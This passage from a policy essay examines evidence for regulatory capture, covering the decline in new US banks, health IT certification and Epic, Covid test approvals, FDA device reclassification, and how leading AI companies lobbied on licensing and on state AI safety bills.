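Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate these explanations. Both worked at the Federal Reserve, which enforces many of these rules, but they wrote in their own names. They used data on about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the chance of a new bank opening in a county depended on its population, incomes and growth, and on the short-term interest rate. A shorter dataset, starting in 1999, added unemployment and residents' credit records. They also included a variable for each major change in banking law, which let the estimated number of new banks rise or fall from the year of the change.

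A bank earns much of its income from the gap between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors. When short-term rates are close to zero, the gap narrows because the bank can't pay depositors much less than it already does. This hurts new banks more because they don't have the older, higher-rate loans that established banks still hold. They also keep more of their money in short-term loans to other banks, about 22 per cent of assets compared with 4 per cent at a typical small bank. Adams and Gramlich found a correlation of 0.92 between new banks' margins and the short-term rate, compared with 0.27 for large banks.

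They then estimated how many new banks would have formed without any new regulation after the crisis. Their model predicted 136 under the conditions of 2006, close to the actual 145. With the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013, but no shift in 2010, it predicted 34. Weak demand and low rates alone would have caused 75 per cent of the fall. Most other versions of the model gave between 61 and 86 per cent.

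When Adams and Gramlich kept the healthy economy of 2006 but added the shift that began in 2010, the model predicted only nine new banks, a fall of 94 per cent. This and the 75 per cent fall attributed to the economy add up to more than 100 because either cause could stop the same investors, so the remaining 25 per cent is not regulation's share. If 100 groups wanted to open a bank, the economy would put off 75 of them. If the other changes put off 94 per cent of the remaining 25, one or two would go ahead.

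The shift in 2010 could reflect Dodd-Frank, the FDIC's stricter conditions, investors' new fear of risk, or some special effect of near-zero interest rates. These all arrived at about the same time, so a yearly on-off variable cannot separate them. Adams and Gramlich said that regulation could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the fall. Their study is good evidence that new banks would have become scarce even without Dodd-Frank, but it doesn't show that Dodd-Frank was harmless.

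Existing banks also expanded into far fewer new local markets than before, and since 1990 this expansion had risen and fallen along with the formation of new banks. Rules that apply only to new banks, such as the FDIC's seven-year period, could not have caused existing banks to expand less. Tighter capital or mortgage rules could have, because they affect both new and existing banks.

The estimate of 75 per cent also depends on the model's use of the logarithm of the interest rate, which makes a fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent count as much as a fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Rates had never been that low earlier in the data, so there was little evidence to show whether this is right. In versions without the logarithm, which Adams and Gramlich included as a lower bound, the economy accounted for less of the decline.

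### What happened when rates rose

The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent by July 2023. If low rates had been the main obstacle, more new banks should have opened. Only six opened in 2023 and six in 2024, although higher rates had increased the income of existing community banks. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) therefore looks for a slower-acting cause, using national figures from 1960 to 2023.

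Jones and colleagues concluded that technology had done the most to reduce the number of new banks. A town with no bank nearby used to be an opportunity for a new one. Now its residents can use a large bank's app, and the large bank can spread the cost of that app over millions of customers. Demand for new banks also fell as young people left rural areas and baby boomers retired. Jones and colleagues found that even if regulation and the capital required to open were cut heavily, the number of new banks would probably stay far below the old average of 185 a year.

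The study is weak evidence that regulation matters little, although technology may well matter this much. Jones and colleagues measured regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily publication of rules on everything from fisheries to aircraft, so a surge in banking rules after 2010 would hardly change the count. They measured technology by the country's total investment in computers and software. That investment has grown fairly steadily for decades, so the effect attributed to technology could come from some other long-term trend.

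The other measure of regulation, the capital a new bank opens with, had a considerable effect. At the average values for the whole period, a typical increase in computer investment meant 88 fewer new banks a year, compared with 57 fewer for opening capital and 34 fewer for Federal Register pages. When the two regulation measures are combined as in the model, the reduction is about 80, nearly as large as the effect of computer investment.

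The longer history is also ambiguous. The number of new banks at the peak of each cycle had been falling since 1983, which suggests that the decline began well before Dodd-Frank. But the total number of banks was falling too. New banks still reached about 2.5 per cent of existing banks at the peak of every cycle until the crisis, when that pattern broke abruptly around 2009.

### Compliance costs at small banks

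Small banks often say that paperwork is ruining them. According to an FDIC count that Jones and colleagues cite, regulators adopted 157 final rules and programmes affecting community banks between 2008 and 2019, about one every 28 days. A bank with 30 employees must work out whether each one applies to it, and may need to hire a consultant to do so. In *How to encourage de novo bank formation*, published by the community banks' trade association, Marshall (2026) traces the shortage of new banks to Dodd-Frank.

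A rise in compliance costs is hard to find in banks' accounts. Adams and Gramlich saw no obvious rise in banks' overheads as a share of assets through 2013. Jones and colleagues found that community banks' overheads fell after the recession and later rose, but stayed below their historical level. But overheads include branches, salaries and computers, so savings on branches could have hidden higher compliance costs. Banks that gave up and sold themselves also drop out of the figures, as do the costs of products that banks stopped offering because of the rules.

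Surveys of compliance costs show a clearer difference by size. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance took up about 9 per cent of overheads at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and about 3 per cent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Gurley and Andreessen are right that compliance is a proportionally heavier burden on small banks. But the survey compares small banks with medium-sized ones, and the largest banks had extra duties that neither group faced.

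The capital requirement may be a bigger obstacle to starting a bank than the paperwork. Industry advisers told Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) that a group could open a bank with as little as $10 million before the crisis, but that regulators have since usually asked for at least $20 million. Inflation accounts for more than half of that increase. Regulators set the higher minimum using their own judgement of what a new bank needs, and they could lower it without repealing Dodd-Frank.

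### Loosening the rules in 2018

Congress softened the Dodd-Frank Act in May 2018. It raised the threshold for the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of them to banks above $100 billion. Banks below $10 billion got a simpler capital rule and, in most cases, an exemption from the Volcker Rule. Regional and small banks benefited most. JPMorgan and the other largest banks remained subject to the full set of rules, which is evidence against the view that they controlled banking law.

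The number of new banks rose from five in 2017 to 13 in 2019. The law may have contributed, but so may rising interest rates and the FDIC's decision in 2016 to reduce its seven-year period back to three years. The increase was also tiny compared with the earlier fall. If the original Act had been the main barrier, relief for small banks should have led more new banks to open.

The law's exemption was meant to make competition fairer, but it also covered a bank large enough to cause a panic. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was below the new threshold when it failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers but also found that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had hindered regulators.

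### The surge in applications

A better test of the regulators' role began in 2025, when officials appointed by President Trump took over the banking agencies and encouraged applications for new banks. The OCC received one application for a new national bank in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 in the first seven months of 2026. Lawson and Mangulabnan (2025) counted 31 applications for national and state charters in 2025, nearly four times the number in 2024. A lawyer told Banking Dive that the "regulatory about-face" behind the surge was the most consequential event of his career.

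Most of Dodd-Frank was still in force, and interest rates were coming down from their peak, so neither repeal nor higher rates can explain the increase. The most likely cause is the officials' attitude. A 2025 law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against the dollar, may also have contributed by giving cryptocurrency companies a new reason to want a charter.

Many of the applicants did not plan to open ordinary banks. Companies offering digital-asset services filed a dozen applications for national charters or conversions to them between January and mid-June 2026, according to Bank Director's *Applicants race to secure national bank charters*. Others wanted trust banks, which typically look after assets and do not take insured deposits, or industrial loan companies, which a carmaker such as Ford can own. These firms may compete with the big banks in payments or car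 loans, but they do not replace the local lenders that disappeared.

Ordinary community banks have recovered more slowly. Eight groups applied for deposit insurance in the first half of 2026, and four banks opened, as Seay and Mangulabnan reported in July. The FDIC approved one bank with $15 million in capital and another with $19 million, below its usual minimum. In August it went further by introducing contingent approval for applicants, according to American Banker's *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*. Advisers to new banks still complained that applicants had little insight into what regulators wanted and struggled to recruit directors with enough banking experience.

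Applications take time to become banks, so the results for 2026 are incomplete. Still, *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* (Sanneh, 2026) cites research suggesting that even sharp deregulation would not restore the number of new banks to its level before the crisis. Regulators seem able to raise applications from a few to a few dozen, but probably can't bring back 150 new banks a year.

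The officials who grant AI licences may deserve as much attention as the statute. Bank applications rose within a year of a change in leadership, although most of the law stayed the same. An AI developer that needed a federal licence could face similar swings, and a start-up with only 18 months of funding might fail before officials more willing to license it took over.

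## Did health regulation shut out new companies?

Health regulation did keep out some new companies, but the best evidence is a study of medical devices rather than the examples the investors chose. Gurley's two health examples are partly right. The federal programme for electronic health records probably helped large software companies, but there is no evidence that officials copied the programme's requirements from Epic, and the fines he mentioned were for alleged fraud and kickbacks. He was right that Germany let in many manufacturers of Covid tests, but about a fifth of the kits in the German evaluation failed. Gil's claim about drug companies is wrong as he stated it.

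### Paying doctors to buy software

In 2009 many American doctors still kept their patients' records on paper. The HITECH Act, part of that year's stimulus law, offered them money to switch to electronic records. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would pay a doctor up to $44,000 over five years. To qualify, the doctor had to use certified software and prove "meaningful use" of it, for instance by giving enough patients a written summary after a visit. From 2015 Medicare also reduced its payments to doctors who had not complied.

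Under Medicare, doctors had to make meaningful use of the software, not just buy it, to receive the $44,000. In Gurley's version, as summarised in This Week Health's *Bill Gurley discusses 'Regulatory Capture' and Epic's dominance in healthcare* (2023), doctors received $44,000 for buying the software and an extra $17,000 for using it.

To get a product certified, a company had to pass tests at an accredited laboratory and then satisfy a separate certification body. The Department of Health and Human Services wrote the criteria and authorised both organisations. Certification was officially voluntary and anyone could legally sell uncertified software, so this was not licensing of the kind Altman proposed. But a doctor who bought uncertified software would lose the subsidy and later pay a penalty, which must have made it very hard to sell.

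The Markle Foundation (2009), which worked on health information policy, foresaw the problem that Gurley described for start-ups with simple products. It warned that paying only for comprehensive systems might "lock out other lightweight, network-enabled solutions". It wanted small practices to be able to qualify with internet-based tools, and the government to reward doctors for using information well, whatever product they had bought. This supports Gurley's argument well because Markle made the prediction before anyone knew which companies would win.

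### Judith Faulkner's seat on the committee

According to TubeGraph, Gurley suspected that officials had copied Epic's features because Judith Faulkner, Epic's founder and chief executive, was a major donor to President Obama and the only corporate representative on "Obama's Health IT Council".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, appointed Faulkner to the Health Information Technology Policy Committee in April 2009; Obama did not. The stimulus law let the office choose 13 of the 20 members, and GAO (2009) lists her as the representative of technology vendors. She was the only vendor among the 13, though the office also appointed a vice-president of the insurer WellPoint that day. Her term was two years, and in 2014 the vendor's seat went to the chief executive of Cerner, one of Epic's main competitors (GAO, 2014).

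The committee could only make recommendations. Its Meaningful Use Workgroup proposed a definition of "meaningful use", which the committee adopted that July and sent to the department (Health IT Policy Committee, 2009). Faulkner therefore had a chance to influence the rules, but so did insurers, hospitals, patients' groups and a trade union.

Another workgroup criticised the private commission that certified records software before the programme began. It said there was "too much attention to specific features and functionality", according to Nextgov's *Health IT* (2009). Gurley made much the same complaint 14 years later. The workgroup had also heard that the commission was too close to vendors. It found no evidence of undue influence but thought the appearance of a conflict mattered. It proposed that the department write the criteria and several organisations compete to do the testing,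 so that no single body did both.

Faulkner's recorded comments don't settle the question. During a committee discussion of why doctors were slow to adopt electronic records, she said that cost was not the main issue for many of the providers she had spoken to. "It doesn't matter what the incentive money is," she added, according to MDedge's *Feds Recommend 'Preliminary Certification' for EHRs*. The remark suggests that she wasn't lobbying for bigger subsidies, but it doesn't show which features she wanted.

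Testing Gurley's suspicion would require comparing the first certification criteria with what Epic and its competitors were selling in 2009. If Cerner's software had the same features, the criteria would have favoured large vendors as a group. Epic's seat on an advisory committee shows only that it had access, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

### What the Justice Department punished

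According to TubeGraph, Gurley said the Justice Department had fined Epic's smaller competitors $57 million and $145 million because their software lacked the required features. Those sums match settlements with Greenway Health in 2019 and Practice Fusion in 2020. A third company, eClinicalWorks, agreed to pay $155 million in 2017.

In all three cases, the government alleged that the company had deceived its certifier. Certified software had to be able to look up any drug in a standard database of codes. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes used in the certification test directly into its program. The Justice Department alleged in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims* that Greenway altered the version it submitted for testing so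 that it appeared to use the required clinical vocabulary. The government also accused both companies of paying customers to recommend their products. Neither case led to a finding of liability.

Practice Fusion's case was worse. The company admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more opioids, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It also allegedly lied about whether users could export their patients' records and switched the export feature off after certification.

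The companies faced enforcement for allegedly lying about their features and for kickbacks. They could have sold the same software without claiming that it met the criteria, although their customers would then have lost the subsidy. Some of the enforcement also helped competition. Both eClinicalWorks and Practice Fusion had allegedly failed to let doctors move their data properly, which makes switching vendors harder. The settlements with eClinicalWorks and Greenway required them to transfer customers' data to a competitor's software without a penalty or service charge.

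These companies were not Epic's closest competitors either, because they sold mainly to doctors' practices, while Epic sold mainly to hospitals and large medical groups. A software technician who had worked for New York City brought the lawsuit that began the eClinicalWorks case, and he received about $30 million of the settlement.

Practice Fusion complicates both sides' arguments. The San Francisco start-up entered the market by giving its software away and making money from advertising, so regulation did not shut out every newcomer. But if it had to cheat to stay certified, the requirements may have been too expensive for a free product to meet honestly.

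The telephone rules of the 1970s worked well because any manufacturer could pass a published test. But the 16 drug codes show that a company can build its product to pass such a test and do little else. An AI developer could do the same if it knew a regulator's questions in advance.

### How much did HITECH help Epic?

Epic was already successful before 2009, having won the contract for the large health provider Kaiser Permanente in 2003. By the end of 2024, about two-fifths of American general hospitals used its software, according to the research firm KLAS.

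*A problem of Epic proportion*, a 2026 paper, attributes consolidation in the health records market to several causes. The HITECH Act set tight deadlines, so hospitals chose vendors that already had the staff and experience to install a large system quickly. Hospitals were also merging, and a merged group usually wants one system. Records software is expensive to build and must be updated as rules change, which favours a company that can spread the cost over many customers. Hospitals that use the same vendor can also exchange records more easily, so each new Epic customer makes Epic more attractive to other hospitals.

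The deadlines better explain how the Act favoured incumbents than Faulkner's committee seat does. A hospital with two years to qualify for several million dollars will probably choose a vendor that has installed a similar system 50 times, even if a start-up's product is better and costs half as much. This would happen even if no one at Epic had influenced the rules.

It is hard to say how much HITECH added to Epic's growth, because almost every general hospital was eligible at about the same time, leaving few good comparisons. The programme did achieve its immediate goal of getting hospitals to adopt electronic records. About one in ten had even a basic system in 2008, and more than four in five had one by 2015. If the rules favoured large vendors, this may still be only weak capture, in which regulation benefits the public overall. A slower schedule, or separate certificates for simple products,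 might have achieved most of the benefit with less harm to start-ups.

### Where "96 of 122" came from

Gurley's second health example was the rapid Covid test, a strip that shows a line if it detects proteins from the virus. The basic technology is decades old and many companies can make it. He said Germany evaluated 122 tests and approved 96, while Americans could buy from only three companies: Abbott, Quidel and Becton Dickinson.

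The German figures come from *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, *Eurosurveillance*, 2021). The German health ministry used the evaluation to decide which tests to pay for with public funds. The evaluation did not determine which tests companies could sell. All 122 were already on the European market, and manufacturers had certified most of them themselves.

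The laboratories tested each kit on the same 50 samples, made by pooling swabs from infected people. They had first used PCR, a slower and more sensitive laboratory method, to measure how much virus each sample contained. To pass, a kit had to detect at least 75 per cent of the 17 or 18 samples with the most virus, which had roughly a million or more copies of viral genetic material per millilitre. People with that much virus are the most likely to infect others.

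Of the 122 kits, 96 passed and 26 failed. The following results show how widely the kits varied:

| Test and manufacturer | Detected, samples with most virus | Detected, all 50 samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Spring (Shenzhen Lvshiyuan) | 100% | 86% | passed |
| Clinitest (Siemens) | 100% | 76% | passed |
| Panbio (Abbott) | 100% | 64% | passed |
| Sofia (Quidel) | 89% | 36% | passed |
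| Veritor (Becton Dickinson) | 83% | 34% | passed |
| Acro (Acro Biotech) | 17% | 6% | failed |

The table partly supports Gurley. Tests from two of his three American companies passed but detected far fewer samples than the best kits from less famous manufacturers. Abbott did better, although its main American home test was a different product. The comparison is only approximate because the laboratories used one batch of each kit and did not measure false positives, which very sensitive kits might produce more often.

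### What the 26 failures mean

The failures were often severe. Two kits detected nothing, and two others reacted to every sample, including samples with no virus, as *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) later clarified. Among 1,000 highly infectious people, the Acro test in the table would have missed about 830, compared with up to 250 for a kit that only just passed.

Nearly all the kits' instructions advertised a sensitivity above 90 per cent. The laboratories also chose the kits from a list that required manufacturers to tell the German government that their products met its minimum standards. Self-certification therefore let in plenty of good products and a large number of bad ones, and buyers could not tell them apart from the manufacturers' own evidence.

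Germany let companies sell first, had the products tested independently, and stopped paying for those that failed. This preserved competition. A little-known company in Shenzhen could get on the same list as Siemens by doing well on the same samples. But people could use a bad kit for months before a laboratory tested it, as the evaluation ran from September 2020 to April 2021. *Rapid comparative evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care antigen tests* (Denzler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster check designed to find poor products.

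Gurley took his best statistic from Scheiblauer and colleagues, who thought the European rules were too loose. They wanted tests to meet minimum requirements for accuracy before entering the market. The European Union was already moving that way. Under a regulation that took effect in May 2022, an outside body has to assess Covid tests, and reference laboratories are supposed to check their performance.

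The FDA had reason to be cautious. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without prior authorisation. Many inaccurate tests went on sale, and the agency tightened its policy in May.

But the FDA's caution also kept out good products. Its minimum sensitivity for rapid tests was similar to Germany's. The rules differed mainly in that companies had to wait for the FDA's review before they could sell in America. Siemens's kit had passed in Germany by April 2021, but the FDA authorised it only at the end of December. Siemens may have caused some of the delay by not applying sooner. By the end of 2021, the FDA had also authorised home tests from ACON and Roche. Gurley's count of three suppliers applies to one point in the pandemic, and the market later became more open.

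### How much more did Americans pay?

Gurley said a test cost 75 euro cents in Germany and about $1.50 to $1.60 in Britain. The American price he quoted is unclear. According to a machine-generated summary on the website Summify, it was $23.99 for seven tests, or $3.43 each, a little over twice the British price. TubeGraph's notes mention a sixfold difference, which doesn't fit a pack of seven. At $23.99 for a pack of two, the price American pharmacies charged for Abbott's home test in 2021, each test would cost $12, more than seven times the British price.

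Americans almost certainly paid more, and slow authorisation is a plausible reason, because three sellers have less need to cut prices than 96. But European governments also bought or paid for huge numbers of tests, and bulk purchasing can lower prices, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Gurley also suspected favouritism, saying that an official involved in the approvals had once worked for one of the three companies. Even if that is correct, a previous job does not show that the official treated competitors unfairly. That would take evidence, for instance, that the FDA rejected other companies' tests that were as good as those it accepted and had equally good supporting data.

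### Have new drug companies stopped growing?

Gil said that Moderna, which he called "an accident of COVID", was the only biopharma company worth $40 billion or more to have started in almost 40 years. He attributed this partly to the cost of clinical trials.

He was writing in September 2023, so his period begins in about 1984. Gilead started in 1987, Regeneron in 1988 and Vertex in 1989, and each was worth well over $40 billion when he wrote. Pfizer had agreed in March 2023 to buy Seagen, a cancer-drug company founded in the late 1990s, for $43 billion.

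A weaker version of the claim is more reasonable, since three of those four companies date from the first few years of Gil's period and very few later ones had reached $40 billion by 2023. But drug companies take a long time to become that valuable. Regeneron got its first drug approved in 2008, 20 years after it started. A company founded in 2005 would have had only 18 years by the time Gil was writing. Alnylam, which started in 2002, passed $40 billion in 2025.

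Successful drug companies also tend to sell themselves to bigger ones before they get that large, as Seagen did. Regulation probably contributes to this, because a large company can pay for final-stage trials involving thousands of patients and already knows how to deal with the FDA. But it also has a sales force in every major country, which would be an advantage even without regulation.

Gil cites an interview with Paul Janssen, founder of a major Belgian drug company, who said that regulators' tests use up most of a drug's development budget and have little to do with real research. Janssen knew the business well, but as a drug maker he was not a neutral judge of which tests are unnecessary. Many drugs fail in trials because they don't work, and without trials patients would find that out after paying for them.

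The modern biotechnology industry started despite strict regulation. Since 1962, Congress has required drug makers to prove that their products work, and Genentech, Amgen, Gilead and Regeneron were all founded after that. Their founding dates don't show whether more such companies would have started, or grown faster, without the rule.

### What happened when device rules were relaxed

Economists disagree about whether requiring regulatory approval hurts new companies. Peltzman argued in 1973 that strict drug review makes innovation more expensive. Carpenter and two colleagues replied in 2010 that review can also help a new company, because customers are more willing to buy from a company they don't know if a regulator has checked the product. The German Covid list may have helped the company from Shenzhen in this way.

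Medical devices offer a better way to measure the effect, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and left others alone. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used this difference to estimate the rules' effects. The FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes. For the riskiest, Class III, a company generally needs clinical evidence, and an industry survey put the average cost of the process at $75 million. For Class II, a company usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. For most Class I devices, it only has to register.

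Rogers compared device types that moved to a lower class with similar types that didn't, before and after the change. If patents for a reclassified device doubled while patents for its comparison group stayed the same, he would attribute the doubling to the new rules. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and companies could not easily predict when the FDA would act. Reclassifying soft contact lenses, for example, took almost ten years.

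His main results were as follows:

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Device types affected | 12 | 56 |
| New companies entering | up 600%, from FDA applications | up 72%, from patents |
| Existing companies expanding into the device | about five times as many | no clear change |
| Price of related medical procedures | no clear change | down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | no clear change | down |

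The 600 per cent increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it started from a very low base. Before the change, a typical Class III device type attracted one completely new company every ten years, compared with about seven afterwards. The effect is still large, and it is the strongest evidence from any of the investors' three industries that approval rules keep newcomers out.

Inexperienced companies gained the most when devices moved from Class III to Class II. Rogers measured experience by how many days a company had already spent waiting for FDA decisions. After a move, the least experienced quarter of companies submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, and the most experienced quarter about 50 per cent more. He also checked whether the newcomers belonged to larger companies. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants that he looked up, one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought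 two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

These results confirm the investors' view that the cost of approval burdens small companies more, but they fit less well with the idea that incumbents want to keep the rules. Existing companies also moved quickly into the market for reclassified devices, so the old rules had been holding them back too. Some manufacturers had petitioned the FDA to reclassify their products, which a company protected by the strict rules would have little reason to do. One of the best-known beneficiaries of the contact lens decision was Acuvue, a brand owned by Johnson & Johnson, one of the largest health companies in the world.

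The price result is somewhat uncertain. Rogers had no direct data on device prices, so he used what insurers paid for outpatient procedures involving each device. He had an AI model match the procedures to the devices. When he used matches made by human experts instead, the estimated price fall was about 14 per cent.

### Why did safety not get worse?

Injuries fell when the government checked devices less, which Rogers attributes to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared the device. A company with a Class I device had no such defence, so it had more reason to prevent injuries.

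Two of Rogers's findings support this. Safety improved more at large companies, which can afford damages, than at small ones, which can go bankrupt instead. And safety did not change in 2015, when the FDA deregulated devices whose makers had already lost the legal defence. In 2023, Hawley suggested lawsuits as an alternative to an AI licence. Rogers's results give that idea some support, but a small company may not be able to pay for the harm it causes, so he suggests requiring such companies to carry insurance.

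The safety figures are the weakest part of the study. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, the economist Matthew Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's injury database added hospitals' reports in 1991 and manufacturers' reports in 1996, the same decade as many of the moves to Class I. Comparing injuries before and after a move is unreliable if the database recorded far fewer of them before it. Rogers got similar results in a later version with other measures, such as serious injuries as a share of all reports. These results make the finding more credible, although a change in who reports injuries could affect that share as well.

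Fiedler also doubted that the results for Class III would apply to other high-risk devices. The FDA chose to relax the rules for the 12 types because they looked relatively safe, so moving a new kind of heart implant to Class II might have very different effects. Rogers agrees that his estimates apply to the safer devices within each class. For moves from Class III to Class II, his main estimate was an increase in hospitalisations, though it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

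The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tended to increase the share of serious injuries if the type was less than about 30 years old, and to reduce it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to a small number of cases, but the reasoning behind them is more convincing. After several decades, engineers know how a device tends to fail and can write standards to prevent it, while testing before sale may be the only way to find out how a new device fails. More than 80 per cent of Class III device types are already over 30 years old, so the FDA could probably let in many more new companies while still reviewing new inventions, the group that frontier AI most resembles.

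## Do the leading AI companies want to be licensed?

The leading AI companies have mostly not acted as if they want to be licensed. In 2024, a year after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, OpenAI opposed California's first major AI safety bill, and by 2025 Altman was warning Congress against rules that would slow the industry down. Google and Meta did not ask for a licence. Anthropic supported state safety laws, but those laws require companies to disclose information rather than get permission. Until 2025, the companies' conduct looked more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry tries to weaken its rules, than like the barrier-building that Gurley and Andreessen predicted. Their conduct became harder to interpret in 2026, when OpenAI began asking for mandatory checks before release.

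The incumbents disagreed from the start. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licences in May 2023. Google told the Commerce Department a month later that it would rather have existing agencies oversee AI than a new regulator. Meta published open-weight models, which a licensing requirement might have prevented, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would end open-source AI. Google could have afforded a licence more easily than almost any other company, so its position counts against the investors' theory.

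### What OpenAI wanted in Brussels

The European Union was writing its AI Act at the time. An early draft set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems on transparency, traceability and human oversight. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents released under freedom of information rules to show what OpenAI had asked for.

Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were concerned that the proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose models as high-risk. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment covering AI that produces text or images a person might mistake for human work. It also asked for permission to make safety updates without a lengthy new assessment,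 and for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave them a shorter list of duties. It is unclear how much OpenAI contributed, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the EU's safety goals.

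Most of this lobbying took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and at least eight months before Altman's testimony, so it does not show the company asking for opposite things at the same time. Altman came closer to doing so in late May 2023, when he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

The two positions are also compatible. Altman wanted licences for much more powerful AI in the future, while the EU was regulating products already on sale. But the combination was convenient, since it would have placed little burden on OpenAI in the short run. It also fits poorly with a plan to keep out competitors, because OpenAI tried to remove the high-risk rules for everyone, including smaller developers who would probably have found them harder to meet.

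### What policy experts saw

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who watch this lobbying closely: current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

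Each interviewee saw a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for university research |
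| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping the coverage that officials read |

Gurley had emphasised campaign money and the movement of people between government and industry, but fewer of the experts stressed these. Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. Some experts expected job moves to become a bigger problem once there were rules to enforce, because the officials who wrote them would be valuable to the companies.

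Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Gurley's worry. Only three discussed companies using policy to reduce competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps most companies out.

A former congressional staffer described a middle position, in which a large company might want the law to require what it already does. Such a law would cost the company nothing but force its competitors to catch up. Viscusi noticed something similar with the cotton-dust rule.

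One of the examples reverses the usual roles, with a newcomer using government connections to try to escape regulation that incumbents would still face. Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from parts of the AI Act.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, citing Andreessen's essay as one example. Their evidence is informed opinion from a small sample, and the table they showed interviewees may have prompted some of the answers. They also finished before the largest fights over American AI laws, when companies had to take a position on actual bills.

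### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He hardly mentioned safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. According to The Washington Post, he said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He had proposed a very similar system two years earlier.

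OpenAI gave up on a licence quickly, which is surprising if a licence would have been valuable protection against competitors. It may have decided that the new administration would never agree. But the company had also changed. Goldman noted that about half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of employees now worked in sales.

### Positions on actual bills

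The companies could support or oppose several bills in California and New York, but none of these would have created a licence. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and made it easier for the state to sue their developers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mainly require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Meanwhile, Congress considered overriding state AI laws altogether.

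| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | opposed | opposed at first, later asked California to toughen it | welcomed the final version | in favour |
| Anthropic | asked for changes, then leaned in favour | supported | had concerns, then welcomed the final version | opposed a ban on state laws without a federal replacement |
| Google | opposed | left criticism to trade groups | little public comment | in favour |
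| Meta | opposed | called it a positive step once signed | opposed through an industry group | in favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz | opposed | critical | opposed | in favour |

SB 1047 is the most informative case because it was the strictest. OpenAI said that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of the state. Two former OpenAI employees replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he was not certain.

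Opposition to SB 1047 is still consistent with the theory that incumbents want barriers to entry. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading companies and spared most start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition is more surprising, because the firm had warned that regulation would favour the largest companies and then fought a bill aimed mainly at them. It argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing the open-weight models that start-ups use.

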